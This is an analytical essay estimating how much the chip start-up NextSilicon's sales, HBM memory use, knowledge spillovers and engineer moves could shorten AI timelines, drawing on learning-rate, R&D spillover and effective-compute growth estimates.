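At a learning rate of 20%, b is 0.32. If the millionth chip costs $100, the two-millionth costs $80, the four-millionth $64 and the eight-millionth about $51. Each 20% saving takes twice as much additional output as the one before. For small increases, 1% more cumulative output lowers the cost by about b%, or 0.32% here.

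Irwin and Klenow estimated an average learning rate of 20% for DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, using the quarterly shipments of 32 firms between 1974 and 1992. They had no data on the firms' costs, so they inferred them from the market price, each firm's market share and a standard model of how competing firms choose their output.

Irwin and Klenow also estimated how much a firm learns from its rivals. In their model, a firm's experience is its own output plus some fraction of everyone else's. They estimated that fraction at about 0.3, whether the rivals were at home or abroad. A firm that has made 10 million chips while its rivals have made 40 million would therefore have the equivalent of 10 + 0.3 × 40 = 22 million chips of experience, more than half of it from its rivals. Little of the learning carried over to new products, however. They found a marginally significant benefit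 from experience with earlier chips in only two of seven generations of memory.

Goldberg and colleagues studied foundries, which are closer to NextSilicon's case. The 2026 revision of their 2024 paper uses 17,089 responses to an industry survey in which chip designers reported what they paid for wafers from 2004 to 2019. The data they used exclude memory chips. Their main estimate of the learning rate is 22%, which assumes that foundries learn from foreign foundries and from their own work on other processes. The estimate drops to 12% if foundries are assumed not to learn from foreign foundries, and to below 5% if they are assumed to learn from neither source.

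The 22% figure relies on the fact that foundries in countries that adopted a process late, such as China, had lower initial prices than the pioneers in Taiwan and Japan. In the model, part of this difference comes from knowledge gained from the pioneers. Government subsidies in the first years of production could also have lowered these prices. Goldberg and colleagues can't rule this out, though they point out that late adopters in several countries started with low prices.

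This uncertainty makes little difference for NextSilicon, because its chips and Nvidia's are made by the same foundry. The timing matters more, because *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, another study of DRAM makers, found that firms learn most at the beginning of a product's life. Apple used TSMC's 5-nanometre process from the beginning. NextSilicon's Maverick-2 arrived about four years later, when TSMC's engineers had already learned most of what they could from the process. Nvidia was also about to move to 3 nanometres, and Goldberg and colleagues estimate that a wafer made on one process gives a foundry less than a fifth as much useful experience for another process as for its own.

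Making the chips for a machine the size of Spectra, Sandia's test machine, would barely lower the cost of AI chips. Spectra's 128 modules contain 256 dies. Even if each die were as large as standard equipment can print, they would fit on about five wafers, or fewer than ten if half of them failed. TSMC has probably made at least 5 million wafers on its 5-nanometre processes. Ten more would add 0.0002% to its experience. With the value of b that Goldberg and colleagues estimate (0.36), that would lower its costs by about 0.00007%, saving an AI company $7 on $10 million worth of these wafers.

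### How HBM reached AI chips

HBM and the packaging that connects it to a processor also had other customers first. A stack of HBM exchanges data with the processor over more than a thousand wires, too many for an ordinary circuit board, so chipmakers usually place the two side by side on an *interposer*, a thin slab of silicon with very fine wiring. TSMC calls its version of this packaging CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate".

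The first CoWoS customer was Xilinx, which made reprogrammable chips for telecoms equipment and for testing other companies' designs. In 2011 it used an interposer to join four dies into a chip too large to manufacture in one piece. Meanwhile, the graphics company AMD was developing HBM with the memory maker SK Hynix because ordinary graphics memory was using too much power. The first product with HBM was AMD's Radeon R9 Fury X, a 2015 gaming card that had 4 gigabytes of the memory.

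Nvidia combined HBM with CoWoS in its 2016 P100, which it sold for both simulation and deep learning. Simulation centres remained important customers for several years. Japan built its Fugaku supercomputer, which started work in 2020, mainly for science. Fugaku has 158,976 processors with 32 gigabytes of HBM each, or about 5 million gigabytes in total.

By the time developers wanted HBM for large language models, several companies could already make it in quantity. These companies would surely have developed something similar for AI eventually, since the limits of ordinary memory were well known. But few AI companies before 2016 could have financed a new kind of memory, so demand from gamers and laboratories probably made it available for AI a few years sooner. NextSilicon can't speed up AI in the same way, because its Maverick-2 uses memory and packaging that AI chip makers had already adopted.

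### The memory shortage

When AI companies are short of memory, other buyers of HBM compete with them. HBM consists of stacked DRAM chips and is made on the same lines as the standard DRAM in servers and personal computers (S&P Global, 2026). Micron, one of the three main manufacturers, has said that HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as standard DRAM, so a manufacturer that shifts wafers to HBM gives up about three gigabytes of standard DRAM for each gigabyte of HBM.

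This was a good trade in the second quarter of 2025, when the HBM3E in AI chips cost more than four times as much as DDR5, the current standard DRAM, according to the market research firm TrendForce (2025). The balance changed within months, as cloud companies installed AI servers faster than expected and began to stock up on DDR5 as well, according to I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*. Both kinds of memory then competed for the same wafers.

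DRAM makers' revenue rose 29% in the last quarter of 2025, to $53.6 billion, according to I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026). It rose another 81% the next quarter, to $97 billion, according to TrendForce figures that IntuitionLabs cites. New factories take years to build, so output could not have grown that much in three months, and nearly all of the increase must have come from higher prices. The research firm Gartner expects memory revenue to triple in 2026, according to Haranas's *The 10 Coolest Semiconductor Startups Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026).

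IntuitionLabs reports that all three manufacturers describe their 2026 HBM output as effectively committed. Zafar reports in *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms* that by the middle of the year, some kinds of DDR5 were earning them more per wafer than HBM. This gives them a reason to make less HBM unless AI chip makers pay more. TrendForce's *HBM Market Outlook* forecasts that contract prices for 2027 will rise severalfold.

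Much of the DDR5 goes into servers that support AI, so the shortage is only partly a competition between AI and other uses. Because of the shortage, any new buyer of HBM in 2026 will probably take some from an existing buyer.

### How much a new order displaces

A new order for HBM raises the price a little. The manufacturers respond by making more and other buyers respond by buying less, until the two responses together cover the order. The size of each response depends on its *elasticity*, the percentage by which quantity changes when the price changes by 1%. If s is the elasticity of supply and d the elasticity of demand, then for a small order:

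share of the order taken from other buyers = d / (s + d)

Irwin and Klenow used a demand elasticity (d) of 1.8 for DRAM, in the middle of earlier estimates. If factories can't expand at all, s is 0 and other buyers lose the full amount of the order. With d at 1.8, they lose 90% of it if s is 0.2, half if s is 1.8 and a quarter if s is 5.4. The 2026 price rises suggest that s is close to zero over a few months. However, AI companies seem less sensitive to price than 1980s computer makers were, and a lower d reduces the share that other buyers lose unless s is zero.

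Supply responds much more over several years. In September 2023 TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said the industry was short of CoWoS packaging rather than AI chips. TSMC then more than doubled its packaging capacity in 2024 and planned to double it again in 2025. An order that took packaging from Nvidia in 2023 could therefore have had little effect on Nvidia by 2026, apart from the effects of having received fewer chips in the meantime.

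The formula also doesn't identify which buyers get less memory. Nearly all the other buyers of HBM make AI chips, so they bear the loss if total HBM output stays the same. But a manufacturer may fill NextSilicon's order by moving wafers from DDR5 to HBM, and then the loss could fall on buyers of gaming computers. AI companies can outbid most other customers, so AI probably loses less than the formula's share.

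### When a laboratory doesn't buy a GPU

Simulation laboratories also buy AI chips. According to Lockwood, by June 2025 Nvidia had announced two major supercomputers for traditional simulation that will use its Rubin GPUs, including Blue Lion at the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre in Germany. If such a laboratory bought Maverick-2 instead while Nvidia's chips were sold out, more of those chips would be left for AI developers, so a company that makes good simulation chips could speed up AI.

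In 2024 Raz thought Nvidia was driving laboratories toward his company, NextSilicon. He told Globes, in *NextSilicon welcomes rival Nvidia's Blackwell platform*, that the launch of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs was "the best thing that could happen to us". He said supercomputer owners didn't need AI features, and that the new GPUs cost twice as much as the old ones and used twice the power for similar performance. Raz was selling a rival product, but Nvidia's own specifications support part of his complaint. Gülen (2026) reports in *Nvidia hits 200 teraFLOP emulated FP64 for scientific computing* that Nvidia's Rubin GPUs can do about 33 trillion FP64 operations a second, slightly fewer than the H100 from four years earlier.

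Nvidia's answer is to imitate FP64 with the low-precision units it built for AI, which it says can raise Rubin's speed to 200 trillion operations a second. The method resembles long multiplication. To calculate 1,234 × 5,678 with a device that can only multiply two-digit numbers, you split the first number into 12 and 34 and the second into 56 and 78. You then do four small multiplications and add the results with the right number of zeros:

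12 × 56 × 10,000 + 12 × 78 × 100 + 34 × 56 × 100 + 34 × 78 = 7,006,652

An FP64 number has 53 significant binary digits, so it splits into about seven 8-bit pieces. Multiplying every piece of one number by every piece of another takes 49 multiplications, or 28 if the software skips the pairs whose products are too small to matter. This method is still worthwhile on a chip whose low-precision units are far more than 28 times as fast as its FP64 units.

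The 200 trillion figure applies only to matrix multiplication. AMD, whose recent chips have had more FP64 hardware than Nvidia's, doubts that emulation will work as well in real applications, according to TechBriefly (2026). Emulation does little for sparse simulations, where memory limits the speed. Briefly's *How Nvidia is using emulation to turn AI FLOPS into FP64* notes that Nvidia has also kept the FP64 hardware.

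If AI chips get better at simulation, NextSilicon will probably win fewer customers. But the customers it does win will be more likely to be ones who would otherwise have bought AI chips, so each sale will free up more AI hardware on average.

On November 16, 2026, Nvidia announced Rubin HPC, a GPU specifically for simulation. It will have more than 50,000 general-purpose cores, compared with about 28,000 in the ordinary Rubin, and special hardware for sparse data, according to *At SC26, Nvidia debuts new Rubin HPC chip, scientific research libraries* (Deutscher, 2026). *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'* (Kampman, 2026) infers from the number of cores that the GPU will have four dies. Nvidia plans to ship it in 2028 and has not disclosed its memory, FP64 speed, power use or price (Peddie, 2026, *Nvidia Rubin HPC targets scientific simulation*).

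Once Rubin HPC is on sale, a laboratory that chooses NextSilicon may be turning down a chip that few AI developers would have wanted. AI would still benefit, but less directly, because Nvidia could use the spare wafers, packaging and probably HBM to make AI chips some months later. Nvidia is also advertising Rubin HPC for AI agents that run simulations to test their ideas, so some AI developers may want it.

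### What Spectra used

Spectra's 128 modules have 192 gigabytes of HBM3E each, or 24,576 gigabytes in total. That would have been enough for 85 of Nvidia's B300 GPUs, which use 288 gigabytes of HBM3E each. Nvidia's newer Rubin GPU uses HBM4. TechDefused reports that a rack of up to 144 Rubins has 41 terabytes, or about 285 gigabytes per GPU, so Spectra has about as much memory as 86 Rubins, or 60% of a rack. Sandia National Laboratories could double Spectra's memory, because each server holds two modules and has room for four.

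Market researchers charge for figures on the world's yearly HBM output, but public data on prices and sales allow a rough estimate. S&P Global puts Samsung's 2025 revenue from standard DRAM at 36 cents, evidently per gigabit, or $2.88 per gigabyte. TrendForce's ratio of four to one between HBM and standard DRAM prices then puts HBM at about $11.50 per gigabyte. Micron put total HBM sales for 2025 at about $35 billion, which would buy about 3 billion gigabytes at that price. Spectra's share of that is 0.0008%, or about four minutes of production. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three, but even then the share would be below 0.003%.

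Whether Spectra took chips away from AI or freed some up depends on what Sandia would have bought instead. NextSilicon says one module matches a leading GPU on the HPCG benchmark, so a comparable machine might have needed 128 GPUs, with 36,864 gigabytes of HBM in total. If Sandia would otherwise have built that machine, choosing Maverick-2 left AI companies with enough extra memory for about 43 GPUs. If it would have bought no HBM, they lost enough memory for up to 85 GPUs. These effects cancel out on average if there was a two-in-three chance that Sandia would have bought the GPUs.

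I would put the chance much lower, at perhaps one in four. Spectra belongs to Vanguard, a Sandia programme for trying out unusual computer designs, and the money would probably have gone to another experiment. These are the resulting estimates for Spectra, with the HBM effects at their largest, when supply can't grow:

| Effect | Direction for AI | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Shared investment and practice | Faster | 5-nanometre chips cheaper by 0.00007% |
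| Competition for HBM | Slower | Up to 85 fewer AI GPUs |
| Substitution | Faster | About 32 more AI GPUs (a one-in-four chance of 128) |

The net loss is at most about 53 GPUs, while Nvidia alone sells millions a year. The loss occurs only once, and it is smaller if manufacturers made extra HBM or took the wafers from standard memory.

A full-size successor to Spectra could have the opposite effect. Today, a laboratory that needs a production machine would usually buy GPUs. If laboratories bought NextSilicon's chips instead, that would probably leave more chips for AI until laboratories can buy Rubin HPC. If NextSilicon sold 10,000 two-die modules a year, they would contain 1.9 million gigabytes of HBM, enough for about 6,700 B300s. That is 78 times as much HBM as Spectra has, but less than six hours of the world's production at the 2025 rate.

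## Shared knowledge and engineers: the capabilities commons

Memory that goes into a Sandia supercomputer can't also go into an AI data centre, but both can use the same idea. If NextSilicon published a better way to arrange programs on a chip, Nvidia's engineers could use it too the next day. A company's size therefore matters less to its effect through shared knowledge than to its effect on factory capacity. A company that uses ten wafers can displace at most ten wafers of AI chips. A good idea from a small company could end up in every AI chip, although most ideas end up in none.

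The capabilities commons, which any AI developer can use, includes published papers, AI models that anyone can download, and open standards, which let products from different companies work together. It also includes open-source software such as LLVM, a set of compiler parts that began as a University of Illinois research project in 2000. LLVM's developers intended it for ordinary programs, but Nvidia has based its CUDA compiler on it since 2012.

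Patents enter the commons in two steps. The patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after filing, so competitors can read it. But they need a licence to use the invention until the patent expires, usually 20 years after filing. NextSilicon co-founder Ilan Tayari says in his 2026 slides that he has written many computer architecture patents. If he filed any in 2018, the year he helped found the company, competitors can already read them but will need a licence to use the inventions until about 2038.

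The skills engineers carry between jobs are harder to see. Someone who has spent years working on a chip knows which approaches failed and why, and companies rarely write this down.

### What gets used up

In the 2022 thread, lc used the phrase "burning the capabilities commons". The metaphor is odd because sharing knowledge doesn't use it up. Something else must be running out, but lc didn't say what.

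The commons could be the time left before dangerous AI. Everyone shares that time, alignment researchers need it, and any advance that brings AGI closer uses up some of it.

It could also be a stock of easy advances, which existing knowledge has made possible but nobody has yet carried out. Whoever makes one of them leaves fewer for others. Economists have some evidence that research as a whole works like this. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors calculated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, describe the pattern with a formula:

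growth rate of knowledge = α × research effort ÷ (existing knowledge)^β

Here α is a constant, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, which they consider consistent with the evidence, doubling the stock of knowledge halves the growth rate that a given research effort produces.

The two readings have different implications for a person who fears AGI. Nothing offsets lost time, whereas using up an easy advance speeds AI up now but leaves less to find later, which partly offsets the speedup.

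The compiler technique *loop tiling* shows how the readings differ. Suppose a program multiplies two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers. It needs each number 1,000 times, but the processor's small, fast memory can't hold both tables, so a simple program may fetch the same number from slow memory repeatedly. With tiling, the program works on blocks of, say, 50 by 50 numbers that do fit, and uses each number 50 times before moving on, which cuts the fetches by a factor of about 50.

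Michael Wolf and Monica Lam's *A Data Locality Optimizing Algorithm* (1991) showed how a compiler could apply tiling automatically to scientific programs. Three decades later, Tri Dao and colleagues applied tiling to attention, the step in which a language model compares each token with the others. Earlier programs wrote the whole table of comparisons to the GPU's main memory. Dao's team's method, *FlashAttention* (2022), calculated the table in blocks inside the chip instead, which made training the language model GPT-2 up to three times as fast.

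Wolf and Lam's paper probably shortened AI timelines by almost nothing. Programmers were already tiling by hand in the 1980s, and if Wolf and Lam hadn't published, somebody else would surely have published a similar method long before FlashAttention appeared in 2022. FlashAttention itself may have shortened timelines somewhat, since its speed-up arrived just as companies began to spend heavily on language models.

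Wolf and Lam added to the stock of easy advances. The opportunity they created went unused until language models made it valuable, and then Dao's team used it. But the stock doesn't seem to have shrunk much, because the team's next two versions were each about twice as fast as the one before. The third version was faster partly because it used new features of Nvidia's H100, so chip designers can also add to the stock.

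The loss of time is closer to what worried people in 2022. If that is the harm, the case against publishing depends on how soon someone else would have had the same idea.

### The tragedy of the commons

Logan Zoellner, who advised readers of the thread to work wherever they would learn the most, called the advance of AI knowledge a *tragedy of the commons*. The phrase comes from a 1968 essay by the ecologist Garrett Hardin about herders who share a pasture. Each herder gets all the money from an extra cow but bears only part of the damage from overgrazing, so they all add cows until they ruin the pasture.

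Suppose 100 companies can each make an AI advance that earns the company $10 million and does $50 million of harm, spread evenly over all 100. Each company is $9.5 million better off if it makes its advance, whatever the others do. But if they all do, each earns $10 million and suffers $50 million of harm.

This explains well why companies don't stop on their own. But the example doesn't support Zoellner's other conclusion, that one person gains very little by abstaining. A company that holds back gives up $10 million and prevents $50 million of harm, which is a good bargain for anyone who cares about the other 99.

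Zoellner's conclusion follows only if somebody else would soon make the same advance. On a crowded pasture, another herder's cow will usually eat the spare grass, but in research, whether someone else would soon make the advance depends on the subject. Thousands of people work on making neural networks run faster on GPUs, but few work on compilers for chips like Maverick-2. An engineer working on those compilers is harder to replace, though fewer AI developers could use the results.

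### Publications and open standards

NextSilicon seems to have taken more from the commons than it has put in. For example, its Arbel processor predicts which way a program will go at each decision point, so that it can start on the next instructions early. It does this with TAGE, a method that André Seznec and Pierre Michaud published in 2006.

Arbel also follows the open RISC-V standard. According to Semicon Leaders Asia, the production version will comply fully with RVA23, a set of features that lets the same software run on chips from different makers. More such chips would give programmers more reason to improve RISC-V compilers. This could help Nvidia slightly. It puts small RISC-V cores in its GPUs as controllers and expected to ship about a billion of them in 2024, but simple controllers need little of the software that a fast server processor does. RISC-V defines only the instructions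 a chip must execute, so NextSilicon can comply with it without sharing Arbel's circuit design.

The company also has a say in OpenMP, a standard for dividing a program among many processor cores. A programmer adds a line above a loop to declare that its steps can run at the same time, and the compiler divides them among the cores. The board that writes the standard announced in June 2025 that NextSilicon had joined, bringing it to 32 members (OpenMP ARB, 2025). Raz said high-performance computing should rest on open systems that don't lock researchers in.

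NextSilicon has a commercial reason to want this. Many simulation programs already contain OpenMP instructions, so a chip that supports them can compete with Nvidia's without customers having to rewrite their code.

AI developers use OpenMP too, because the framework PyTorch relies on it to spread work over CPU cores. But most neural networks run on GPUs through Nvidia's own software, and a better OpenMP wouldn't change that. Open standards would help AI more if they made it easy to switch from Nvidia's chips to others, since competition could then lower the price of AI chips. OpenMP is unlikely to do this, because so little AI code for GPUs uses it.

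### Engineers who change jobs

According to his slides, Tayari was a senior staff engineer at Mellanox, an Israeli company that made supercomputer networks, and also worked at Integrity Project, a software firm that Raz founded and Mellanox bought in 2014. Tayari left to help start NextSilicon before Nvidia bought Mellanox. He therefore took his experience away from what is now a major AI supplier, the opposite of what people worried about in 2022.

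The flow of engineers could easily reverse. NextSilicon had more than 350 employees by June 2025, according to OpenMP ARB, and many of them could work for Nvidia without leaving Israel. Nvidia already had 2,500 people there when the Mellanox deal closed, according to its chief executive's *Letter From Jensen* (Huang, 2020).

In *Learning-by-Hiring* (2003), Jaeyong Song, Paul Almeida and Geraldine Wu studied what companies gain from such moves. They used patents to follow engineers who left American semiconductor firms for foreign ones, and to check whether the new employer's patents built on the old employer's work. This was more likely when the engineer's expertise was far from what the new employer already knew. So a dataflow specialist might teach Nvidia more than another GPU designer would.

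The time the engineer spent elsewhere counts against this gain. Suppose she could work at Nvidia for ten years, or at NextSilicon for five and then at Nvidia for five. If the years at NextSilicon make her 20% more productive than she would otherwise have been, Nvidia gets the equivalent of six years' work from her instead of ten. AI loses work overall unless the experience doubles her productivity. But if she would otherwise have spent those five years designing phone chips, AI gains the equivalent of one year's work.

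### Mellanox and other acquisitions

An acquisition moves a whole company's knowledge at once. Mellanox is the best example of non-AI hardware work that became important to AI in this way.

Mellanox became known for InfiniBand, a type of network that lets one computer read another's memory without interrupting the other's processor. Since 2016, its switches have also been able to add up numbers as they pass through. Simulations need such sums, for instance to find the total energy of a system whose parts are spread over thousands of machines. Training a neural network on many machines requires a sum for every weight at every step, so Mellanox had already solved a problem that AI developers would soon face on a huge scale.

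ZDNet's *Nvidia closes $7 billion Mellanox purchase* (2020) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, first discussed the deal with his Mellanox counterpart at a supercomputing conference in November 2018. When the deal closed in April 2020, Mellanox supplied the networks for six of the world's ten fastest supercomputers. In his letter to staff, Huang gave a shared commitment to high-performance computing as the first reason for the $7 billion purchase, and then described how AI was changing data centre design. Dion Harris, a senior director at Nvidia, instead puts AI first in Globes' *Mellanox makes Nvidia world's biggest communications co* (2026), saying that Nvidia bought Mellanox after identifying the need to expand and develop AI. Harris was speaking after the AI boom had made the purchase look brilliant, so Huang's letter is better evidence of Nvidia's thinking at the time.

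Mellanox's quarterly revenue was $429 million just before the deal closed. The business that grew out of it took in $21 billion in the quarter to October 2026, according to Globes' *Nvidia Israel Q3 revenue jumped to $21b* (2026). That is 49 times as much and about a fifth of the $107.6 billion NVIDIA reported for its whole data-centre business.

These figures overstate what simulation work contributed to AI. Nvidia's networking revenue includes sales of NVLink, its own system for connecting GPUs, which it launched before buying Mellanox. Without Mellanox, AI companies could also have used faster versions of Ethernet, the standard network for ordinary data centres, as some now do.

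The sale probably mattered less than the technology. Huang wrote in his letter that Nvidia had already chosen Mellanox's networks for its AI systems, and several other companies wanted to buy Mellanox. AI developers would have had access to its products under most possible owners. Still, engineers who built networks for simulation in 2010 unintentionally contributed to AI, and the sale put their successors to work on it directly.

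A more recent case is Ampere Computing, which designed general-purpose processors for cloud servers. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group and one of OpenAI's largest backers, completed its $6.5 billion purchase of Ampere in November 2025. SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, had said that Ampere's expertise would help bring about "artificial super intelligence". Tayari's slides mention AMD's purchase of Taalas, but this is less relevant because Taalas already made AI chips.

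Anyone who joins NextSilicon takes a similar risk, since an AI company could buy it and an ordinary employee would have no vote.

### What economists have measured

Cases such as Mellanox come to mind because they turned out to matter, so they may not be typical. Economists have tried to estimate the average spillover from a company's research and development (R&D), which is difficult because other companies may benefit by learning from the R&D but may also lose customers to it.

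*Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) separated these effects by using one measure of how much companies patent in the same fields and another of how much they sell in the same industries. A company should benefit when others that patent in its fields spend more on R&D, and suffer when its competitors do.

The measure of closeness runs from 0 to 1. If one company has half its patents in processors and half in compilers, and another has all its patents in processors, their closeness is 0.71. If the second company has built up $1 billion of R&D, it adds $710 million to the pool from which the first can learn. A company that patents only in batteries adds nothing, because its closeness to the first is 0.

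Patterns in such data could mislead because a rise in demand for computers, for example, might lead all computer companies to sell more and do more research at the same time. Bloom and colleagues therefore used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which make R&D cheaper for some companies than for others regardless of demand.

They found that the return to society was at least twice the return to the company doing the research. Lucking and colleagues repeated the analysis with data up to 2015 and 1,985 listed US companies instead of 705. They calculated the yearly returns on an extra dollar of R&D as follows:

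return to society = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231) = 0.577

return to the company = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.5 × 0.086) = 0.136

The 2.345 is the typical company's output per dollar of accumulated R&D. A 1% increase in a company's own R&D raises its output by 0.015%, and a 1% increase in the pool of R&D it can learn from raises its output by 0.231%. A 1% increase in competitors' R&D lowers a company's market value by 0.086%. Lucking and colleagues assume that half of this drop reflects lost output and half reflects lower prices.

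An extra dollar of R&D therefore adds about 58 cents a year to the economy's output, 54 cents of it at other companies. The company that spent the dollar gets only about 14 cents, and 10 of those come from taking business away from competitors.

### The Bell patents

The US government once opened a large part of the commons through an antitrust lawsuit. To settle it in 1956, Bell, the telephone monopoly whose laboratories invented the transistor, agreed to license all its existing patents without charge, including those unrelated to telephones.

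Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, matched Bell's patents with similar patents from other companies and measured how much later inventions built on each group by counting citations in new patents. In a 2017 version of the study, Watzinger and colleagues estimated that 17% more later patents built on Bell's work than otherwise would have. Young and small companies accounted for most of the increase.

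The increase was lasting, but it occurred only outside telecommunications. Bell still controlled the telephone business after 1956, so a newcomer had few ways to sell a better telephone part but many ways to sell a better computer part. This supports the idea behind Cale's worry, that knowledge can have most of its effect in an industry its inventors weren't serving.

Bell's patents were already public, so the whole effect came from permission to use them. NextSilicon has given no such permission. The 17% gain also came from freeing the patents of perhaps the best industrial laboratory in the world.

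### Why the averages may not fit NextSilicon

Lucking and colleagues' calculation assumes that all companies are the same size and equally connected to others, but NextSilicon is small, privately owned and unusual. Bloom and colleagues found that smaller firms' research brings lower returns to society because they tend to work in technological niches where few others can use what they learn.

Dataflow chips are such a niche. A better method for laying out a program on NextSilicon's grid is useless on a GPU, but several of the companies that could use it make dataflow chips for AI. So NextSilicon's spillovers are probably small in total, but an unusually large share of them may go to AI.

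As a rough estimate, NextSilicon spends $70 million a year on R&D, assuming 350 employees who cost $200,000 each and all work on R&D. At the average rate of 54 cents per dollar, one year's work would add about $38 million a year to other companies' output. Nvidia spends that much on operating expenses about every nine hours. If AI companies received a fifth of the benefit, they would get less than $8 million a year.

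Output in dollars is also a poor measure of AI progress. A published idea that cuts the cost of training by 1% might earn its inventors nothing and still help every AI developer. Averages also hide rare successes. An engineer who joined Mellanox in 2005 and used an average to estimate the company's future contribution to AI would have greatly underestimated it. For most hardware start-ups, though, the average is probably too high, since many fail before anyone learns much from them.

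### How open AI research still is

AI developers have become more secretive about their best work since lc wrote about the commons. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training data and training hardware from its 2023 technical report on the model. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun to delay some important papers on generative AI by six months. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academic researchers score companies on what they disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. New criteria and newly scored companies may account for part of the fall.

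Other companies have been giving away models that are nearly as good. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best downloadable models were about three months behind the best models overall. Tayari's slides from August 2026 list four new public models since April, all from Chinese companies: DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3, Minimax H3 and Qwen 3.8.

Secrecy has not stopped ideas from spreading quickly. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and hid the training method and most of the reasoning. About four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a downloadable model that performed about as well on mathematics and programming, along with a paper describing how to train it. Within weeks, other groups reproduced parts of the method on small models. Knowing that o1 worked may have been one of the most useful things DeepSeek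 learned from OpenAI, and a company cannot hide that a product works while selling it.

DeepSeek has also shared what it knows about hardware. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) explains how the company trained a large model on 2,048 Nvidia GPUs and which changes to chips and networks would have helped. A simulation-chip company that wanted to enter AI could use those changes as a list of requirements without hiring any AI researchers.

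Labs that don't publish their own research can still read other people's, so a paper by a NextSilicon engineer would reach the most secretive labs as easily as the open ones. Keeping the paper private would delay labs only until someone else had the same idea. That might take a few months for a method that makes GPUs faster. It could take years for a method that works only on dataflow chips, but most AI developers would have no use for that method in the meantime.

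## How much extra computing power would move AI timelines

The estimates of NextSilicon's effects so far are in different units: a few dozen GPUs, less than a millionth off the cost of a wafer, and a few million dollars of other companies' output. Converting them into days requires knowing how fast effective compute is growing. A company that adds 1% to effective compute brings a milestone forward by the time AI developers would otherwise have taken to add that 1%.

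### From compute to days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumes in its model that AI reaches a milestone when effective compute reaches some threshold. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) compares ways to estimate the effective compute needed for an "automated coder", an AI that the leading AI company would keep even if that meant firing all its human programmers.

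If effective compute is E today and multiplies by G every year, it will be E × G^t after t years. It reaches the threshold M when

t = ln(M/E) / ln(G)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A company that raises effective compute by a fraction e changes E to (1 + e) × E, which shortens the wait:

time saved = ln(1 + e) / ln(G) years

M has dropped out, so we can work out how much time an extra 1% of compute would save without knowing how much compute AGI needs. Forecasters disagree enormously about that amount.

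For example, suppose that each year compute grows fourfold and algorithms become six times as efficient, so G is 24. One percent more compute then saves 0.00995 / 3.178 = 0.0031 years, or about 1.1 days. Doubling effective compute would save about 80 days, and adding 0.01% would save about 17 minutes.

When computing power grows faster, a given addition brings AI timelines forward by less, because developers would soon have had the same compute anyway. Someone who thinks AI is advancing very quickly therefore has less reason to worry about a small chip company, at least in this respect.

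### How fast effective compute grows

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. Our World in Data, which covers a wider set of models, puts the growth at 4.3-fold a year since 2010. Assuming fourfold growth is therefore slightly conservative.

The fivefold growth comes mostly from spending. According to Epoch AI, training costs have been rising 3.5-fold a year, while AI chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. Together, these give 5.2-fold growth a year.

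The world's stock of AI chips has grown more slowly. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that it has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports 2.6-fold growth over the latest year. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. Training runs can grow faster than the stock of chips for a while by using a larger share of it for longer, but not indefinitely.

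Estimates of algorithmic progress vary much more. The sixfold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), which put AI models and the difficulty of benchmarks on a common scale. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) measured the gains directly by training small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If those gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

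That is probably too low for the leading labs. Patel and Han's largest runs used 10^19 operations, less than a millionth of what a frontier model takes, and they covered only *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The labs also keep their best methods and data to themselves. At the high end, Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) mentions rumours of tenfold gains a year.

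Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that recent growth in what models can do has come mainly from algorithmic progress. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Our World in Data lists an estimate of 9.4 × 10^26 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At G = 24, nine times as much compute should be worth more than eight months of progress, but OpenAI's lead was not that large. Differences between companies' algorithms evidently matter a great deal, which makes a few extra chips look less important.

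These estimates give a wide range for G but a much narrower one for the time saved, because the formula uses G's logarithm:

| Assumption | Compute, per year | Algorithms, per year | G | Time saved by 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rumoured algorithmic gains | 5× | 10× | 50 | 0.9 days |
| Main case | 4× | 6× | 24 | 1.1 days |
| Slow | 2.5× | 1.9× | 4.75 | 2.3 days |
| Spending stops growing | 1.5× | 1.9× | 2.85 | 3.5 days |

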